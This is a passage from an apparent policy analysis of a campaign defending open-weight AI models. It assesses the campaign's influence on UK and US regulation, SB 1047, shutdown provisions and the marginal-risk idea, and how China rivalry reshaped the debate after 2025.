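| UK policy, 2023–2026 | No licensing | No licences and no frontier law | A Lords committee did | A policy older than the campaign; alignment with Washington |

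The British government had decided against licensing before anyone in the campaign asked it to. In the US, Congress failed to pass a popular privacy bill that had no comparable opposition. Both cases suggest that a general licensing system would probably have failed even without the campaign.

The campaign's influence is easier to see in the details of policy. Few people besides open developers and their allies had reason to ask whether a duty to shut down a model should cover other people's copies, or how a volunteer group could measure its electricity use, so lawmakers who changed those provisions were probably responding to them. The campaign probably also helped marginal risk, a fairly technical idea, move from an academic paper to a letter and then into a government report within six months.

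The campaign's influence is difficult to separate from that of corporate lobbying because some of the lobbyists belonged to the campaign. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz defended open models in public and opposed SB 1047, in which they had a financial stake. The March 2024 letter is better evidence that the campaign's arguments could persuade officials without corporate pressure, since no large AI company signed it. But it was addressed to an agency that already sympathised with those arguments. Newsom was a harder test of them, but he heard from the companies and the open developers at the same time.

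Since 2025, rivalry with China has probably done more for open models in Washington than the campaign's original arguments, and supporters have adapted to this. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warned that rules penalising open models would hand leadership in them to other countries, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposed a legal safe harbour for open weights. In 2023 the campaign argued that startups and researchers should be able to use whichever models they liked. But an official who values open models mainly as a way to compete with China can support American ones and restrict Chinese ones, even though many of those startups use Chinese ones.
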